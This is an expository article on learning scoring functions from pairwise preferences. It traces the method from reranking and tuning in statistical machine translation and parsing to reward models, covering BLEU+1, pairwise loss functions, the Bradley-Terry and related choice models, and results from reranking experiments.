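# Learning to score outputs from pairwise preferences, from machine-translation tuning to reward models

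## Candidates, scores and comparisons: the background

Systems that produce whole sentences, parse trees or answers can usually produce many different outputs for one input, and they need a way to tell the better ones from the worse. Machine-learning methods that learn from pairwise preferences fit a function that gives each output a score, using judgements that one output is better than another. Researchers in statistical machine translation tuned their systems this way in the 2000s and early 2010s. Developers of language models now use closely related methods to train reward models, which are neural networks that score a model's answers.

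### Outputs with parts

Most textbook machine learning predicts something simple, such as yes or no, or a single quantity. Structured prediction covers problems where the output has several parts that depend on one another. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025), a paper on using language models for such problems, applies the term to any task of predicting several related components of one structured object. *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) defines it formally. Each output is a vector (y₁, …, y_T) of variable length, and every possible output has a cost. In parsing, for example, the input is a sentence, the outputs are trees that show its grammatical structure, and a tree's cost measures how badly it matches the correct tree.

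The trouble is how many outputs there are. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but no program can look at each one to find that out. *Learning to Predict Combinatorial Structures* (2009) writes the prediction step as

ŷ = argmax f(x, z), over all outputs z,

where f is a joint scoring function: it takes an input x and an output z together and returns one number for how well they fit. "Argmax" means the z that gives the largest value. Finding it is one of the main difficulties in the field.

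Exact search works when the score breaks into small local pieces. Suppose a program labels each word of a sentence with its part of speech, and the score depends only on neighbouring labels. The Viterbi algorithm then finds the best sequence quickly by moving through the sentence and keeping only the best path to each label. But Daumé and colleagues point out that if the score depends on the previous k labels, the work grows as lᵏ, where l is the number of labels. With 40 labels and k = 5, there are about 100 million combinations.

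So practical systems search only approximately, using a score that is quick to compute, and many then apply a better score to a shortlist. A candidate is one complete output that a system could give for an input, and the generator is the system that produces candidates. In statistical machine translation the generator was a decoder, a search program that assembles translations out of phrases or grammar rules. Today it is more often a language model. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) describes a language model as a probability distribution over all strings, in which a string's probability is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the symbols before it, times the probability of stopping after the last one. Anyone with access to the model can draw as many candidates from it as their computing resources allow.

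An N-best list holds the N candidates that the generator scores highest for one input. These lists can be long. *ORANGE* (Lin and Och, 2004), a paper on how to judge translation metrics, used 1,024 candidates for each of 872 Chinese sentences.

(Reinforcement learning has its own word for the generator, "policy". Daumé and colleagues borrow it for a classifier that makes one decision after another. Some of the translation literature means something else by it, namely a choice of one candidate for each sentence in a set.)

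### The scoring function

Splitting the work between a generator and a second scorer not only saves time but also lets the scorer use a wider range of features. In *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing* (Collins and Koo, 2005), a base parser proposes a set of parses for each sentence, with probabilities that give an initial ranking, and a second model reorders them. Because the second model only scores a list of finished trees, it can use any features of a tree, even overlapping ones, without needing a way to search with them. However, a reranker can never pick a tree that the base parser failed to propose.

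For a long time the standard scoring function was linear. The designer describes each candidate with a list of numbers, the feature vector φ(x, y), and the score is a weighted sum of them:

h(x, y) = w · φ(x, y).

The conference slides *Tuning As Ranking* (2011) give examples of features: how fluent the translation is, how many words it has, how often "he" occurs in it, and even whether it alliterates. The weight vector w determines how much each feature matters. The paper behind the slides, Hopkins and May (2011), *Tuning as Ranking*, introduces a tuning method called PRO (pairwise ranking optimization) and contains a toy example with two French sentences and two features.

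| Source sentence | Candidate | Features | Score with w = [−2, 1] | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| il ne va pas | he goes not | [2, 4] | 0 | 0.28 |
| | he does not go | [3, 8] | 2 | 0.42 |
| | she not go | [6, 1] | −11 | 0.12 |
| je ne vais pas | I go not | [−3, −3] | 3 | 0.15 |
| | we do not go | [1, −5] | −7 | 0.18 |
| | I do not go | [−5, −3] | 7 | 0.34 |

"He does not go" scores (−2 × 3) + (1 × 8) = 2, the highest of the three candidates. Changing only the weights can change the winner. With w = [1, 0], it would be "she not go". The last column comes from a gold metric, a measure that the experimenter treats as the truth. Learning means finding weights that order the candidates as that column does.

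With w = [−2, 1], the right candidate scores highest for both sentences. Lower in the ranking, "I go not" outscores "we do not go", although its gold score is lower. No weights [a, b] reproduce the whole gold order. The order for the second sentence requires b > 3a and b < 2a, so both weights must be negative. But "he does not go" outscores "he goes not" only if a + 4b is positive. A linear score with these two features therefore can't express the ordering. More features might help, and so might a nonlinear function.

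A neural scoring function takes the second route, and in a sense the first as well, since it learns its own features. The network reads the input and the candidate as text and returns a number. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) puts linear and neural scores in one framework. A scalar function, the energy, gives each whole configuration a value, lower for better ones, so a score is an energy with its sign flipped. A function that is linear in its weights is a special case. Picking the best of several sampled responses is then one way to look for low energy.

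Their framework also makes plain why comparisons suit this kind of problem. An energy E defines a probability for each output,

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) adds up exp(−E) over every possible output for the input x. For sentences nobody can compute that sum. But two candidates for the same input share the same Z, and it cancels when one divides their probabilities. The ratio depends only on the difference between two scores, both easy to get. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual assumption about how scores relate to preferences, has the same convenience.

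A language model's own probability for a response can serve as a score. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) divides the logarithm of that probability by the number of tokens, the word pieces in which the model writes, and measures how often the better response in a pair has the higher score. Without the division, long responses would tend to lose just because they are long, since each additional token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one. The main reason to train a separate scoring function is that likely text is not always good text. It is also not obvious how to get a score from a model that is only prompted. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* treats this as an open problem and compares several methods.

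Rescoring a list of candidate outputs is still common. Jiang, Lin and Ren (2022), in *PairReranker*, rerank neural outputs for summarisation, translation and constrained text generation by comparing them two at a time. Cheng, Züfle and colleagues (2025) say that reranking with an external scorer remains simple and effective for translation. Because a large scorer requires a lot of computation, they propose scoring only part of the list.

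### BLEU, and BLEU for one sentence

In machine translation, the gold metric was usually BLEU, which compares a system's output with one or more human reference translations. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU computes the fraction of the output's n-grams (runs of n words) that also occur in a reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four fractions and applies a brevity penalty, which lowers the score of output shorter than the references. Without this penalty, a system could score well by translating only the few words it was most likely to get right.

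BLEU scores a test set as a whole. It adds up the matches over all sentences before dividing, and it applies the brevity penalty to the total length, so the contribution of one sentence's translation depends on the translations of all the others. In Hopkins and May's terms, BLEU does not decompose into a sum of local scores. This is fine for grading a system, but it doesn't help someone decide which of two translations of the same sentence is better.

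BLEU easily gives a misleading score when it is computed on a single sentence. Waszczuk's lecture slides from the winter of 2018–19 give the example of the reference "Israeli officials are responsible for airport security" and the candidate "Israeli officials responsibility of airport safety". Three of the candidate's six words and one of its five word pairs match the reference, but no run of three or four words does. BLEU takes a geometric mean of these match rates, so one zero makes the whole mean zero, and the candidate scores the same as complete nonsense.

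BLEU+1 fixes this by adding one to the number of matches and one to the total for every n above 1, a smoothing method that goes back to Lin and Och. The fractions for the airport sentence become 3/6, 2/6, 1/5 and 1/4, and their geometric mean is about 0.30. The same calculation gives 0.71 for a second candidate in the slides, "airport security Israeli officials are responsible". Both candidates have six words, so their brevity penalty is the same and the second scores higher. A candidate that shares no word with the reference still scores zero.

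Hopkins and May use BLEU+1 only to decide which of two candidates is better, and use ordinary BLEU to evaluate the finished system. The smoothing only removes accidental zeros, so "safety" in place of "security" still gets no credit. Lin and Och also warn that a metric can match human judgments well over a corpus without matching them on individual sentences.

### Why compare instead of grade

If a reader marks translations out of ten, "he does not go" probably deserves a ten, but so does "he isn't going", and perhaps "he's not going". Training that treats one reference output as right and everything else as wrong would penalize the system for good translations. The formal definition of structured prediction avoids this by giving every output its own cost. This works when a formula can compute the cost on demand, but people can't assign costs to 10⁴⁰ outputs by hand.

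Translation quality also has no natural unit, so there is no fact about whether a translation should score 0.42 or 0.6. Human evaluators have often scored adequacy (how well the translation carries the meaning) separately from fluency (how well it reads). A single score has to weigh one against the other, and there is no agreed weighting.

People use rating scales differently. One rater may give mostly sevens and eights and another mostly fours and fives, even though they agree completely about which translations are better. If their scores are averaged, a candidate's score depends partly on who rated it. Asking each rater to compare two candidates for the same sentence removes this effect. Lin and Och call human judgements of translation "often inconsistent and very expensive to acquire", and comparison removes only some of the inconsistency, because two raters who care differently about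 fluency will still disagree over which candidate is better.

A comparison also loses information. In the toy example, "We do not go" scores 0.18 and "I go not" scores 0.15, and both are bad translations of *je ne vais pas*. The resulting preference pair, two candidates for one input with a label for the better one, records which candidate won but not that the margin was narrow or that both were bad.

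Research on ranking, much of it about search engines, distinguishes three ways to train a score. Pointwise learning fits each candidate's score to its own label. For *il ne va pas* the targets would be the gold scores 0.42, 0.28 and 0.12, and training penalizes any departure from them, even one that makes all three scores 0.3 too high, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Pairwise learning uses only the score gap, the preferred candidate's score minus the other's. It would therefore treat the scores 2, 0 and −11 as faultless, although they are far from the gold scores. Listwise learning evaluates the whole ordering at once, here one of six possible orderings, so it can penalize an error at the top of the list more than one at the bottom.

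These approaches differ in the penalty, though the raw labels may be the same. BLEU+1 gives each candidate a number, which would be enough for pointwise learning, but Hopkins and May turn the numbers into pairs, following work on ranking from 1999 onwards. A person who ranks four answers likewise produces six pairs. The number of pairs grows quickly with the length of the list. A list of 1,024 candidates contains 523,776 pairs, and learners usually use only a fraction of them.

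### The cycle

These pieces form a loop. The generator produces candidates for a set of inputs, and a metric, a person or another model compares some of them. A learning algorithm fits the scoring function to the comparisons. The system then uses the new score, and if that changes what it produces, the loop starts over.

Hopkins and May describe the version that translation researchers used for tuning. It begins with an empty pool of candidates and an arbitrary weight vector. In each round, the decoder uses the current weights to produce an N-best list for every sentence and adds it to the pool. The optimiser then looks for weights that do well on the whole pool. The decoder searches with these new weights in the next round, so the generator and the scoring function are hardly separate.

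Tuning runs for more than one round because an N-best list contains only the candidates that scored well under the old weights. If the pool contains no absurdly short translations, for example, nothing in the data prevents the optimiser from rewarding shortness, and the next N-best list may be full of three-word sentences. Once those enter the pool with their low gold scores, the next fit can correct the mistake.

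SEARN, an algorithm by Daumé and colleagues, uses a similar loop. It runs the current policy over the training data, tries each possible next step at each point, and estimates the resulting loss by completing the output from there. It then trains a new classifier on these losses, mixes it with the current policy and repeats. SEARN learns from the losses of single steps, while pairwise tuning learns from comparisons of whole candidates, but both generate their training examples with the current system.

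A score can be used to pick the best of a generator's candidates or to change the generator so that it produces better ones. According to Dai and Du, fine-tuning moves the search computation into training, while selection repeats it for every input. A reranker like that of Collins and Koo can work in a single pass, because its scores never change which parses the base parser proposes. Direct preference methods update a language model from the pairs without a separate scoring model.

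## Loss functions that turn a comparison into a training signal

### Counting misordered pairs

The obvious way to grade a scoring function is to count the preference pairs it puts in the wrong order. In Hopkins and May's toy example, the weights [−2, 1] order five of the six pairs correctly, all except "we do not go" against "I go not".

*Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) relates this count to Kendall's τ, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings. If two rankings of the same items disagree about Q of the P possible pairs, then τ = 1 − 2Q/P. For example, two rankings of five web pages that disagree about three of the ten pairs have τ = 0.4. *An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences* (Freund, Iyer and colleagues, 2003) uses a weighted count, because some comparisons matter more than others or rest on better evidence.

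The number of misordered pairs is a poor guide for training, though. Moving the weights from [−2, 1] to [−2, 1.01] changes nearly every score a little, but the number of misordered pairs stays at one. It changes only when two candidates swap places. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, so an algorithm that follows slopes can't use it to decide how to change the weights. Trying out all the weights isn't practical with more than a few features. Joachims points out that finding the linear score with the fewest misordered pairs is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. If some weights order every pair correctly, linear programming finds them quickly. The problem is hard when no such weights exist, because the algorithm then has to choose which pairs to leave misordered.

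Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate, a penalty that is easier to handle than the count and tends to fall when the count does.

### Ranking as classification

For a linear score, the problem turns into one that machine learning had already solved. Let a be the preferred candidate for an input x and b the other one. The score gap is

w · φ(x, a) − w · φ(x, b) = w · (φ(x, a) − φ(x, b)) = w · d,

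where d is the difference vector. So a outscores b exactly when w · d is positive, and that is the test by which a linear classifier puts d in the positive class. These are the six difference vectors in the toy example, with the gaps under w = [−2, 1]:

| Preferred candidate | Other candidate | Difference vector | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| he does not go | he goes not | [1, 4] | 2 |
| he does not go | she not go | [−3, 7] | 13 |
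| he goes not | she not go | [−4, 3] | 11 |
| I do not go | we do not go | [−6, 2] | 14 |
| I do not go | I go not | [−2, 0] | 4 |
| we do not go | I go not | [4, −2] | −10 |

Reversing a pair flips the signs of its difference vector, so the negative example [−1, −4] carries the same information as the positive example [1, 4]. The boundary between the classes passes through the origin, so the classifier needs no intercept.

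In *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression* (1999), Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer worked out this reduction for graded data, such as documents marked relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant. They proved that the number of inversions on a training set is proportional to the number of classification errors on the pairs. In a test on artificial data with five grades, their pairwise method learned from far fewer examples than a classifier that treated the grades as unrelated classes. Ordinary regression on the grade numbers did about as well as the pairwise method, but the researchers had spaced the regression thresholds to match its error tolerance.

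Regression and fixed grades make less sense for translations and parses. Shen and Joshi (2005), in *Ranking and Reranking with Perceptron*, point out that a parse's rank only describes its place among the other parses of the same sentence. The third-best parse of an easy sentence may be better than the best parse of a hard one. A method that learns cut-off scores between ranks would therefore need a separate set for each of the 36,000 sentences in their training data, which had about 27 parses per sentence. Learning from the differences between candidates for the same sentence avoids the need for cut-offs.

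### Four penalties on the score gap

Once the data are difference vectors, nearly any loss from binary classification will do. Write m for the score gap. Four losses cover most of the literature:

| Loss | Formula | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 | Pull towards a larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | max(0, −m) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 if m < 0, otherwise 0 |
| Hinge, margin 1 | max(0, 1 − m) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 if m < 1, otherwise 0 |
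| Exponential | exp(−m) | 7.389 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.050 | exp(−m) |
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−m)) | 2.127 | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.049 | 1 / (1 + exp(m)) |

The pull is the negative slope of the loss. For a linear score, the gradient with respect to the weights w is −pull × d, so each training step moves w in the direction of d by an amount proportional to the pull.

The perceptron, a classifier from the 1950s, applies this by adding the difference vector to the weights whenever a pair is in the wrong order. In the toy example, the only misordered pair has the difference vector [4, −2], and [−2, 1] + [4, −2] = [2, −1]. This is the old weight vector with its signs flipped, so the update corrects that pair but misorders the other five. Because no weights order every pair correctly, the perceptron never stops updating on these data.

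The perceptron does stop updating if the pairs are separable, meaning that some weights order all of them correctly. Shen and Joshi prove this for a version that updates whenever the preferred candidate's score doesn't exceed the other's by more than a margin τ. With the same margin for all pairs, it makes at most (2τ + 4R²)/γ² updates, where R is the length of the longest feature vector and some weight vector of length one gives every pair a score gap greater than γ. The margin also rules out the degenerate solution in which all the weights are zero. The plain perceptron loss is zero for those weights, even though they give every candidate the same score.

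Herbrich and colleagues add a margin by adapting the support vector machine, or SVM, a classifier that tries to keep its boundary well away from the examples. For each pair i they require

w · dᵢ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ, with ξᵢ ≥ 0,

and minimise ‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which pair i falls short of the required gap. Its smallest permitted value is max(0, 1 − w · dᵢ), which is the hinge loss. The penalty on the size of w is essential, because otherwise one could turn any positive gap into a gap of 1 by multiplying all the weights by a large number. The constant C sets how much a violation costs relative to large weights. Joachims's ranking SVM solves nearly the same problem, and he used it to learn from the links that people clicked on in search results.

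A pair that clears the hinge margin has no further effect on training. Five of the six toy pairs already clear it, and the sixth has a loss of 11.

RankBoost, the algorithm in Freund and colleagues' paper, uses the exponential loss. It builds a score as a weighted sum of crude rankings, each of which might only separate candidates above some threshold on one feature from those below it. It also keeps a weight for every pair. In each round it picks a crude ranking h, adds it to the score with a coefficient α, and multiplies each pair's weight by exp(−α × the gap under h), so pairs that h puts in the wrong order count more in the next round.

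Suppose h scores every candidate 0 or 1. It orders pairs with 60% of the total weight correctly and pairs with 20% wrongly, and ties the rest. The best coefficient is α = ½ ln(0.6/0.2), about 0.55. The update lowers the weight of the correct pairs from 0.6 to about 0.35 and raises the weight of the wrong pairs from 0.2 to the same value. Under the new weights h does no better than chance, so the next round needs a different ranking. The new weights add up to about 0.89 before the algorithm rescales them. Freund and colleagues prove that the product of these sums over all rounds is an upper bound on the weighted share of misordered pairs. The proof relies on exp(−m) being at least 1 whenever m is zero or negative, so the exponential loss never falls below the count of misordered pairs. The hinge loss and the logistic loss divided by log 2 have the same property.

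Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, introduced RankNet, which applies the logistic loss to the output of a neural network. They built it for a web search engine and had data from 17,004 queries. The logistic loss is smooth, and the size of its gradient shrinks gradually as the gap grows, from 0.88 at a gap of −2 to 0.5 at 0 and 0.05 at 3. The gradient never reaches zero, so training keeps widening a gap that is already large unless something else limits the scores.

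### The logistic loss as a model of choice

The logistic loss also follows from a much older statistical model. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry analysed experiments in which people compare items two at a time. Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, names food technology, marketing research and sports among the main applications. The model gives each item a positive strength π and assumes that

P(a preferred to b) = πₐ / (πₐ + π_b).

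An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. If the score s is the logarithm of the strength, dividing the top and bottom by πₐ gives

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sₐ − s_b))),

the logistic function of the score gap. A gap of 1 means a probability of 0.73, and a gap of 3 means 0.95.

Maximum likelihood then picks the scores under which the observed choices are most probable. If the choices are independent, the probability of all of them is the product of the separate probabilities. Its negative logarithm is

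Σ log(1 + exp(−mᵢ)),

summed over the pairs, which is the logistic loss. Minimising one is therefore the same as fitting the other. The entry *Bradley Terry model* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes a version by A. Springall in which the log-strength is a weighted sum of measured variables. That is a linear scoring function, and fitting it amounts to logistic regression on difference vectors without an intercept.

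The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a different model in 1927. Each item produces an impression that varies between occasions around a fixed average, and a person prefers whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. If the variations are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, the probability of preferring a to b is Φ((sₐ − s_b)/c), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and c depends on the spread.

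With c = 1.702 the two curves are nearly the same for moderate gaps. At a gap of −2 the loss is 2.12 under Thurstone's model and 2.13 under Bradley and Terry's. The curves separate in the tails because large upsets are much less likely under the normal distribution. At a gap of −6 the losses are about 8.5 and 6.0, and at −10 they are about 20 and 10. Thurstone's loss grows roughly with the square of the error, whereas the logistic loss approaches a straight line. Extreme upsets are rare, so it takes a lot of data to tell which curve fits better, but the choice matters when some labels are wrong.

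People usually use the Bradley-Terry model because it is convenient. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects several arguments that lead to the model and adds that, under plausible constraints, it maximises an explicit measure of simplicity for models of pairwise comparison. That may be a good reason to try it first, but it isn't evidence about how people choose between outputs.

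Burges and colleagues also found the original formulation with strengths too restrictive. If a always beats b, b's strength must be zero, so b can't always beat c. Similarly, a probability of exactly 1 requires an infinite gap between the two scores.

### Mislabelled pairs

The exponential loss is much more sensitive to a wrong label than the hinge or logistic loss. If the score puts a pair in the right order with a gap of 5 but the label is wrong, the gap used in training is −5. The hinge loss is then 6 and the logistic loss 5.007, and each has a gradient of magnitude about 1 with respect to the gap. The exponential loss and the magnitude of its gradient are both 148. For a correctly labelled pair with a gap of 1, the exponential gradient has magnitude 0.368, so it takes about 400 such pairs to balance the single error if their difference vectors point the opposite way. Under the logistic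 loss it takes about four. RankBoost's reweighting shows the same sensitivity, because a pair that stays in the wrong order gains weight each round, whether it is hard or mislabelled.

Burges and colleagues say that the linear tail of the logistic loss is "likely to be more robust" to noisy labels than a quadratic cost. "Likely" is fair, since they argue from the shape of the curve. When the model strongly disagrees with a wrong label, the gradient still stays near its maximum, so the label keeps pushing the model toward the wrong ordering.

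All three losses score the majority's choice higher despite noisy labels when the same pair is judged many times and the score can take any value. If nine of ten judges prefer a, the average logistic loss is lowest at a score gap of log 9, or 2.20, the exponential loss at half of that, 1.10, and the hinge loss at 1. Wrong labels become harmful when the scoring function uses the same weights for many pairs, because training then misorders some correctly labeled pairs to reduce the penalty on a mislabeled one.

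The example also shows how well each loss preserves information about the judges' disagreement. With six judges out of ten in favour, the best gap falls to 0.41 under the logistic loss and 0.20 under the exponential loss, but remains 1 under the hinge loss. The hinge gap therefore shows which candidate the majority prefers, but not how large the majority is.

### Constants that drop out

Every pairwise loss leaves something undetermined. If c(x) is any number that depends only on the input, replacing s(x, y) by s(x, y) + c(x) changes no gap:

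(s(x, a) + c(x)) − (s(x, b) + c(x)) = s(x, a) − s(x, b).

If we add 100 to all three scores for *je ne vais pas* and leave those for *il ne va pas* unchanged, the training loss stays the same. We therefore cannot tell from the comparisons whether a score of 7 for one sentence is better than a score of 2 for another.

In a linear model, a feature with the same value for every candidate, such as the length of the source sentence, is zero in every difference vector, so its weight gets no training signal. The same is true of a constant added to the output of a neural network. Burges and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the model doesn't have to learn something that has no effect on the ranking.

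Doubling all the scores preserves every ranking but changes the losses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it also changes the predicted probabilities. If one output scores 1 point higher than another, doubling the scores raises the predicted probability that it is preferred from 0.73 to 0.88.

### Full rankings, ties and strength of preference

Judges often give more than a single better-or-worse label. When someone ranks several candidates, one can break the ranking into pairs and apply a pairwise loss to each. The Plackett-Luce model, from work by Duncan Luce in 1959 and Robin Plackett in 1975, assigns a probability to the whole ranking instead. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best candidate out of all of them, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three candidates ranked a, b, c,

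P = exp(sₐ) / (exp(sₐ) + exp(s_b) + exp(s_c)) × exp(s_b) / (exp(s_b) + exp(s_c)).

With two candidates, the Plackett-Luce model is the Bradley-Terry model, and adding the same constant to every score likewise leaves the probabilities unchanged. With three candidates a, b and c whose scores are equal, Plackett-Luce gives each of the six possible rankings a probability of 1/6. Three independent Bradley-Terry comparisons give each ranking only 1/8, because two of the eight equally likely outcomes are cycles, such as a beating b, b beating c and c beating a. A person who writes down a ranking can't produce a cycle, so treating the three pairs as independent evidence overstates how much the person has told us.

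Ties and divided opinions fit into the logistic loss with a small change. Burges and colleagues let each pair have a target probability P̄ and use

−P̄ m + log(1 + exp(m)).

If P̄ = 1, this is the ordinary logistic loss. The slope is the predicted probability minus P̄, so training pushes the gap up or down until the predicted probability equals P̄. If seven of ten judges prefer a, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. A tie has the target 0.5 and pulls the two scores together. Using targets below 1 also offers some protection against wrong labels, because if every label gets a target of 0.9, no pair pushes its gap past 2.20.

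Scores can match all the targets only if the targets are consistent with one another. If a beats b with probability 0.6 and b beats c with probability 0.6, the score gaps add up, so a must beat c with probability 0.69. If judges instead split evenly between a and c, no scores can fit all three targets exactly, and the fitted scores will be a compromise among them.

Training on ties doesn't necessarily help. In Burges and colleagues' test with an artificial ranking function, adding about 20,600 tied pairs to 101,858 others left the network's accuracy on new pairs at about 69%. A target of 0.5 also doesn't give the probability of a tie. P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper added that probability to the Bradley-Terry model in 1967. In their model, a wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(m − t))), where t is a threshold above zero. The probability that b wins is the same formula with the sign of m reversed,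 and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With equal scores and t = log 2, each outcome has a probability of one third.

A judge may also say how much better one candidate is. One option is to multiply the loss by an importance weight, as Freund and colleagues do. This makes a pair pull harder but doesn't change the gap at which the pull fades. The other option is to require a wider gap. Meta's developers did this in 2023 for the reward models of Llama 2, a family of language models, with the loss

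log(1 + exp(−(m − μ))),

where the margin μ grows with the judge's stated strength of preference. In one of their settings it was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for a negligible difference. A gap of 3 on a "significantly better" pair then has a loss of 0.693 instead of 0.049, so training continues to widen it.

Subtracting the margin has the same form as Rao and Kupper's threshold and can be interpreted similarly. If stronger verdicts need larger score gaps, the expression inside the logarithm corresponds to the probability that a judge gives a verdict at least as strong as the one recorded. The fixed margins 3, 2, 1 and 0 are still a guess about how far apart the verdicts lie on the score's scale.

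Shen and Joshi had varied the margin for another reason. A reranker outputs only its top candidate, so an error near the top of the list matters more than one near the bottom. They made the required gap between ranks i and j proportional to 1/i − 1/j, which gives 0.9 for ranks 1 and 10 but only 0.014 for ranks 21 and 30. The base parser's F-score, which combines precision and recall, was 88.2 on a standard parsing test. Training on all pairs with equal margins reduced it to 88.0, while uneven margins raised it to 89.8. When the training pairs compared only the best parses with the rest, the margins made little difference, and the scores were 89.5 with equal margins and 89.6 with uneven ones. The uneven margins seem to have helped mostly by keeping the many unimportant pairs from dominating training.

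### Finding the weights

All four losses in the table are convex functions of the gap, so their curves never bend downwards. For a linear scorer, the gap is linear in the weights, so the total loss is also convex in the weights and any local minimum is also a global minimum. Minimizing the hinge loss with its penalty on ‖w‖² is a quadratic program, for which good solvers already existed. Joachims adapted his own SVM software for it, and a standard logistic regression program can minimize the logistic loss. If the pairs are separable, the logistic and exponential losses have no minimum at finite weights, because scaling up weights that separate the pairs always reduces the loss further. Penalizing large weights or stopping training early keeps the weights from growing without limit.

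The number of pairs is a bigger practical problem. *Large-scale Kernel RankSVM* notes that one can treat the ranking SVM as a special case of an ordinary SVM, but that the usual dual form then has one variable per pair. Shen and Joshi estimate that a file of all the difference vectors for 1,000 sentences, with 1,000 candidates each and 20 features per candidate, would take about 40 gigabytes.

Their faster algorithm avoids writing out the pairs. It scores each candidate once, compares the scores, and keeps a running tally of how much to add or subtract for each candidate. It updates the model's weights only after going through the whole list. For k candidates with d features, the work falls from the order of k²d to k² + kd, or from 20 million operations to about one million in their example. RankBoost has a different shortcut for data in which every good candidate beats every bad one. Since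 exp(s_b − sₐ) = exp(s_b) × exp(−sₐ), the weight of a pair is the product of two weights, one for each candidate. With 100 good candidates and 900 bad ones, the algorithm can store 1,000 numbers instead of 90,000.

A neural scorer has no fixed feature vector to subtract, but the chain rule leads to almost the same update. If θ stands for the network's parameters, the gradient of the loss for one pair is

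−pull × (∂s(x, a)/∂θ − ∂s(x, b)/∂θ).

RankNet runs the network on one candidate, stores the intermediate values, runs it on the other with the same parameters, and then computes the derivatives for both. It trains by stochastic gradient descent, taking a small step after each pair or batch of pairs. The loss is still convex in the gap, but the gap is no longer linear in the parameters, so training is no longer guaranteed to reach the best solution.

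How much the network improves on a linear scorer depends on the data. Burges and colleagues generated an artificial ranking with a random neural network, then trained a linear scorer and a small two-layer network to learn it, using the same loss for both. With 100 training examples, each ordered about 82% of new pairs correctly. With 12,500 examples, the linear scorer reached 90.1% and the network 97.7%. On a second ranking, generated from random polynomials, the linear scorer reached 69.0% and the network 69.3%.

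## Reranking and tuning translation systems with pairs

### Reranking parses

Michael Collins introduced his parse reranker in 2000, and Collins and Koo later described it in full. The training data contained about a million parses. Each parse had over 500,000 possible features, nearly all of them yes-or-no facts, such as whether the tree uses a particular grammar rule. Another feature was the logarithm of the base parser's probability, so setting every other weight to zero would reproduce the base parser's ranking.

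Collins didn't compare every parse with every other. For each sentence he paired the best parse on the list with each of its rivals, so a list of 27 parses gave 26 pairs instead of 351. He used RankBoost's exponential loss with a weight for each pair:

Σ S × exp(−m),

where m is the score gap and S is the difference in quality between the two parses. Ranking a slightly worse parse above the best one therefore costs less than ranking a terrible one above it. On development data this worked better than giving all pairs the same weight.

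In each round of training, the algorithm picks the feature that most reduces the loss and changes only that feature's weight. Because most features occur in only a few trees, Collins and Koo could run 100,000 rounds with work equivalent to about 40 passes through the data, instead of the 100,000 passes a naive program would need. The reranker raised the parser's F-score from 88.2 to 89.75, which removed about 13% of its error.

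### Reranking translations

Shen, Sarkar and Och tried to do the same for translation in *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation* (2004) and found that the parsing methods fitted it badly. A parser's training data has one correct tree per sentence, but a translation test set often has several reference translations. When two candidates are each close to a different reference, it is hard to say which is better, and Collins's pairs all depend on knowing the best candidate.

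The lists are also much longer. The team that prepared the translation data found that reranking needed at least 1,000 candidates per sentence for a reasonable gain in BLEU. Training that only separates the top candidate from the other 999 never compares the second-best translation with the worst. It may also lower the scores of good translations because they resemble a different reference.

Shen and colleagues proposed two algorithms. One, the splitting algorithm, sorts each list by the gold metric, labels the top r candidates good and the bottom k bad, and ignores the rest. With ten candidates and r = k = 3, this leaves nine pairs to order correctly instead of 45. In their experiments, they set the cut-off at 300 in lists of 1,000.

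The algorithm is a perceptron that keeps the same kind of running tally as Shen and Joshi's. It compares every good candidate with every bad one, requires the good one to score higher by a fixed margin, and updates the weights after processing the whole list. Like theirs, it eventually stops if some set of weights separates the good candidates from the bad ones in every list by a margin.

Splitting discards the order within the good group, although the difference between ranks 1 and 300 could be useful. The other algorithm, ordinal regression with uneven margins, keeps some of this information. Shen and Joshi had developed it for parsing, with required score gaps proportional to 1/i − 1/j for ranks i and j. In the translation experiments, it compared two candidates only if they were at least 20 ranks apart and the better one's rank number was at most half of the other's. Rank 1 can be paired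 with rank 21, but rank 100 can be paired only with ranks numbered 200 or higher. Each update is proportional to the required score gap, so a mistake on ranks 1 and 21 moves the weights about 190 times as far as one on ranks 100 and 200.

Shen and colleagues tested both on the Chinese-English task of the NIST 2003 evaluation, a translation competition run by the US standards institute. The baseline system had learned from about 170 million words of English. There were 993 sentences for training the reranker and 878 for testing it, each with a 1,000-best list. A summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University had already produced 450 features for these lists and combined some of them using MERT, the standard tuning method of the time. The results in BLEU were:

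| Method | Six baseline features | Four selected features added | Larger combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERT | 31.6 | 32.6 | 32.9 |
| Splitting | 31.7 | 32.8 | 32.6 |
| Uneven margins | 31.4 | 32.7 | 32.9 |

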